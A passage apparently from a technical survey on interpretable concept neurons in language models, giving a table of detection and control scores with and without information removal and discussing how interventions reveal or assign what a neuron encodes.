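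| Labels | Detection, with removal | Detection, without | Control, with removal | Control, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp sentiment (2) | 98.6 | 98.3 | 95 | 69 |
| Film sentiment (2) | 96.4 | 96.8 | 82 | 57 |
| News topics (4) | 94.4 | 94.2 | 85 | 52 |
| Encyclopedia categories (14) | 99.2 | 99.3 | 76 | 21 |

The neurons detected their labels equally well in both versions, so a detection test could not have distinguished the two. Without removal, the generator evidently took much of its sentiment from the free part, and setting the neuron had far less effect. On the film sentences, however, removal made the generated text about twice as hard for another language model to predict.

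Interventions, which delete a feature or set it to a new value, add evidence about whether a model uses that feature. Espinosa Zarlenga found that interventions during training can also give a code its meaning. The researcher set chosen neurons of an ordinary network to the true values of bird concepts and rewarded correct answers, but never trained the neurons to predict the concepts. The neurons learned to predict them anyway, with a ranking score of 0.81.

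Intervening on a code risks giving it unfamiliar values, as Xu and colleagues found with their VAE, and it also changes everything the code contains. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a concept named "sports" that also encodes gender. The concept's calculated contribution to each word would be exactly right, and so would the predicted effect of turning it up, but the name would still be incomplete. Researchers would have to measure gender in the output as well as sport to discover this, and they can only measure the attributes they think to check.
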